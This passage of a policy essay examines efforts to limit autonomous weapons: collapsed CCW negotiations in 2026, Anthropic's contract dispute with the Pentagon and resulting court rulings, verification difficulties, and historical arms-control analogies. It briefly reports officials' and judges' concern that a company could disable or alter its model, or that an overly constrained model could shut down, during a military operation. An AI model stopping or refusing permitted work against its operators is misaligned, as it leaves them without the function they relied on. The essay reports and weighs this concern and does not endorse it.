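Binding rules could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols on particular weapons. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

Its review conference met in November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted it within a year, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian.

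*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets to show that someone objected to it. On Friday night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" to win Russian and American support. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

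The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it will be binding. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result more favorably, as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Both descriptions are fair, but Russia or the United States can still block any further step.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States about equally. The evidence against Russia is more specific, since its delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States seems to have helped weaken the text earlier in the week and at an expert meeting in September. Løvold does not accuse China of blocking anything, but that doesn't show that China wanted strict rules, since a government can stay quiet while another does the blocking.

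States that want a treaty could now write one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, began to leave it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage smaller armies from using them. It would do less to limit the rivalry between the great powers, and members might leave it where war seemed most likely.

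Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, had already called a global convention unrealistic for now. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Geiss, in a lecture in Beijing on 30 June, suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, though nobody has done so yet.

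### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also set limits, as the AI company Anthropic tried to do. Its contracts for military use of its Claude models barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might yet prove critical to national defence, and had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans'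 movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was over who decides how the military uses Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time for an exception to its rules. If so, that was a serious objection, because the military can't wait for a company's permission while missiles approach. Michael also feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war, and cited an executive who had questioned its use in one operation.

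On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Two courts have since disagreed about the designation.

In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Once the military had a Claude model, Anthropic could not see how it was used, alter it or shut it down. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". The judge concluded that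 the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that the majority read this law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military will need new versions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly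 enforced its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government. The second designation stands in the meantime.

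Anthropic's refusal has done little directly to limit autonomous weapons. Language models do not yet steer weapons, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 did not stop Maven either. Indirectly, Anthropic's example may encourage other companies to refuse, or the cost, which Anthropic puts in the billions of dollars, may deter them.

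### What an inspector could check

Anthropic had a contract with a friendly government and still could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping to it. A rival state's inspectors would have a harder job. They could count drones, as inspectors once counted American and Soviet missiles, but could not tell from the outside whether the software waits for a person to approve each attack.

Inspectors might ask to read the drones' software. The owner would object, because an enemy could use the same code to learn how to fool the drones. Even with full access, inspectors would learn only what was installed that day. If 100 drones in a fleet of 1,000 carried forbidden software, checking 50 at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. But checking all 1,000 would find nothing if the owner kept the software on a server, ready to install on the first day of a war.

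A drone's hardware gives a few clues about whether a person approves its targets. The Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have approved its final choice of target. Finding an antenna is much weaker evidence of human approval, since the software may not wait for a signal.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that militaries could prove their compliance after an attack. A military would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's command, and give an international body a short code computed from the record. The code would reveal nothing about the attack. In a dispute, investigators could ask for the record and use the code to check that nobody had changed it. The scheme depends on the military registering every attack, and it would not detect an officer who approved 500 targets without looking at them.

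### Blinding lasers and submarines

Verification may matter less than this suggests, because the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has been fairly successful without inspections. When CCW members agreed to it, a Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale, and the US Army was developing a portable laser that could have damaged eyes. The United States, China and Russia all eventually joined, and no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon since.

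The rules on submarines were much less effective. In 1930 and 1936, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a safe place. Lifeboats on the open sea did not normally count as safe. Germany joined in 1936. On 3 September 1939, the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. Germany had told its captains to follow the rules, but it abandoned the rules within months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

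How much militaries gave up by obeying explains the difference better than poor verification does, since violations of the submarine rules were easy to see. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship lost the concealment that protected it, and the ship might have a gun or call for help by radio. The submarine also had no room for the people it was supposed to save. Sinking merchant ships could decide a war against an island nation such as Britain or Japan. An army that gave up blinding lasers lost little, since it could still shoot the same soldiers and use lasers to measure distance or disable sensors.

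The laser ban may get too much credit, because armies might have lost interest in the weapons anyway. But comparing it with the submarine rules is still useful for judging rules on autonomy. A rule that a person must approve every attack looks more like the submarine rules. Under such a rule, a drone would have to abandon its attack if an enemy jammed its radio link, and a ship waiting for approval may be too slow to stop a missile. Governments might sign the rule in peacetime and drop it soon after a war starts.

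### Agreements that ask for less

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be closer to the laser ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed one in 2021, along with a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Militaries want machine speed mainly against missiles, aircraft and vehicles, so they would give up less. Investigators could also find some violations by examining wreckage, as in Zaporizhzhia. But the Zaporizhzhia evidence came from one side in the war, and a treaty would need investigators both sides trusted.

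The ban would leave large gaps, since a drone aimed at a truck or a propane tank can still kill people. An army short of drone pilots would also have more reason to break it than armies ever had to break the ban on blinding lasers, because infantry do most of the fighting in Ukraine.

Rules for encounters govern behaviour that both sides can see, not the software behind it. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other and would signal their intentions when close together. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft. It might require the craft to keep a minimum distance, show a recognisable signal, and leave targeting radars off near a rival's vessels.

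Such rules could have stopped the cycle of drones reacting to each other in the example of the disputed reef. If agreed distances and signals had prevented nine out of ten mistaken shootings there, the chance of at least one mistaken shooting over ten years would have fallen from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. The rules would not stop a government that wanted a clash, and they would also have to apply to crewed ships nearby.

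Hotlines are even simpler, but they work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. A hotline also cannot stop a clash that lasts ten seconds. It could help in the hours afterwards, when each government is deciding whether the clash was an accident, especially if officers had agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange.

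A state can also try to show restraint on its own. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They look for signals that a state with aggressive plans would be reluctant to send, such as a public promise that would damage the state's reputation if broken.

Such promises may fail if a state becomes much stronger and stops caring about its reputation, or if a new government wants different things from the one that promised. Patell and Guest are writing about AI that could overturn the balance of power. A state would gain less by cheating with drones, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter it, provided the cheating is discovered. If secretly automating attacks were worth 10 units to a state and exposure did it 15 units of harm, the promise would hold only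 if the chance of exposure were above two-thirds. Detection that reliable would be hard to achieve for software. A physical signal might be more convincing, such as stationing only short-range drones near a rival's coast, because a software update cannot give them more range.

### Does restraint help the rival?

Russia reportedly tested drones that choose their own aiming points over Zaporizhzhia from May 2026, and in November it refused even to negotiate about limits. Critics of restraint see this as how rivals behave. If American drones had to wait for approval and Chinese ones did not, China could jam the American links and keep fighting. Even with working links, waiting for approvals would slow a large American swarm. In the game where states choose whether to automate or hold back, the state that held back alone likewise did worst.

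Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the state that practises it, by making an unwanted war less likely. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. Some restraint also does a state little harm even if its rival cheats. An American president gains nothing from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons just because Russia might let one do so. Thorough testing also helps the side that does it, unless it delays the weapon until after the war.

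This reply is weaker for rules that slow down a defence. A navy that switched off its automatic guns to reassure China would lose ships, and no serious proposal includes that. Attacks on ground targets are the difficult case, because requiring approval sometimes means losing the chance to attack and sometimes prevents a disaster like the one in Minab.

A state could also hedge by developing and testing software that chooses targets, but installing it on its drones only if a rival cheated. Restraint would then be less risky because drones can be updated easily, which is also why verification is so difficult. But a rival that knew about the software might not feel reassured, and officers would take longer to adapt than drones would take to update. When the US Navy switched to unrestricted submarine warfare in December 1941, the order took hours, but many captains had trained for years to be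 cautious. The navy replaced about 30 per cent of its submarine captains in 1942. A military that wanted to be able to make a similar switch with drones would have to train its officers for both ways of fighting.
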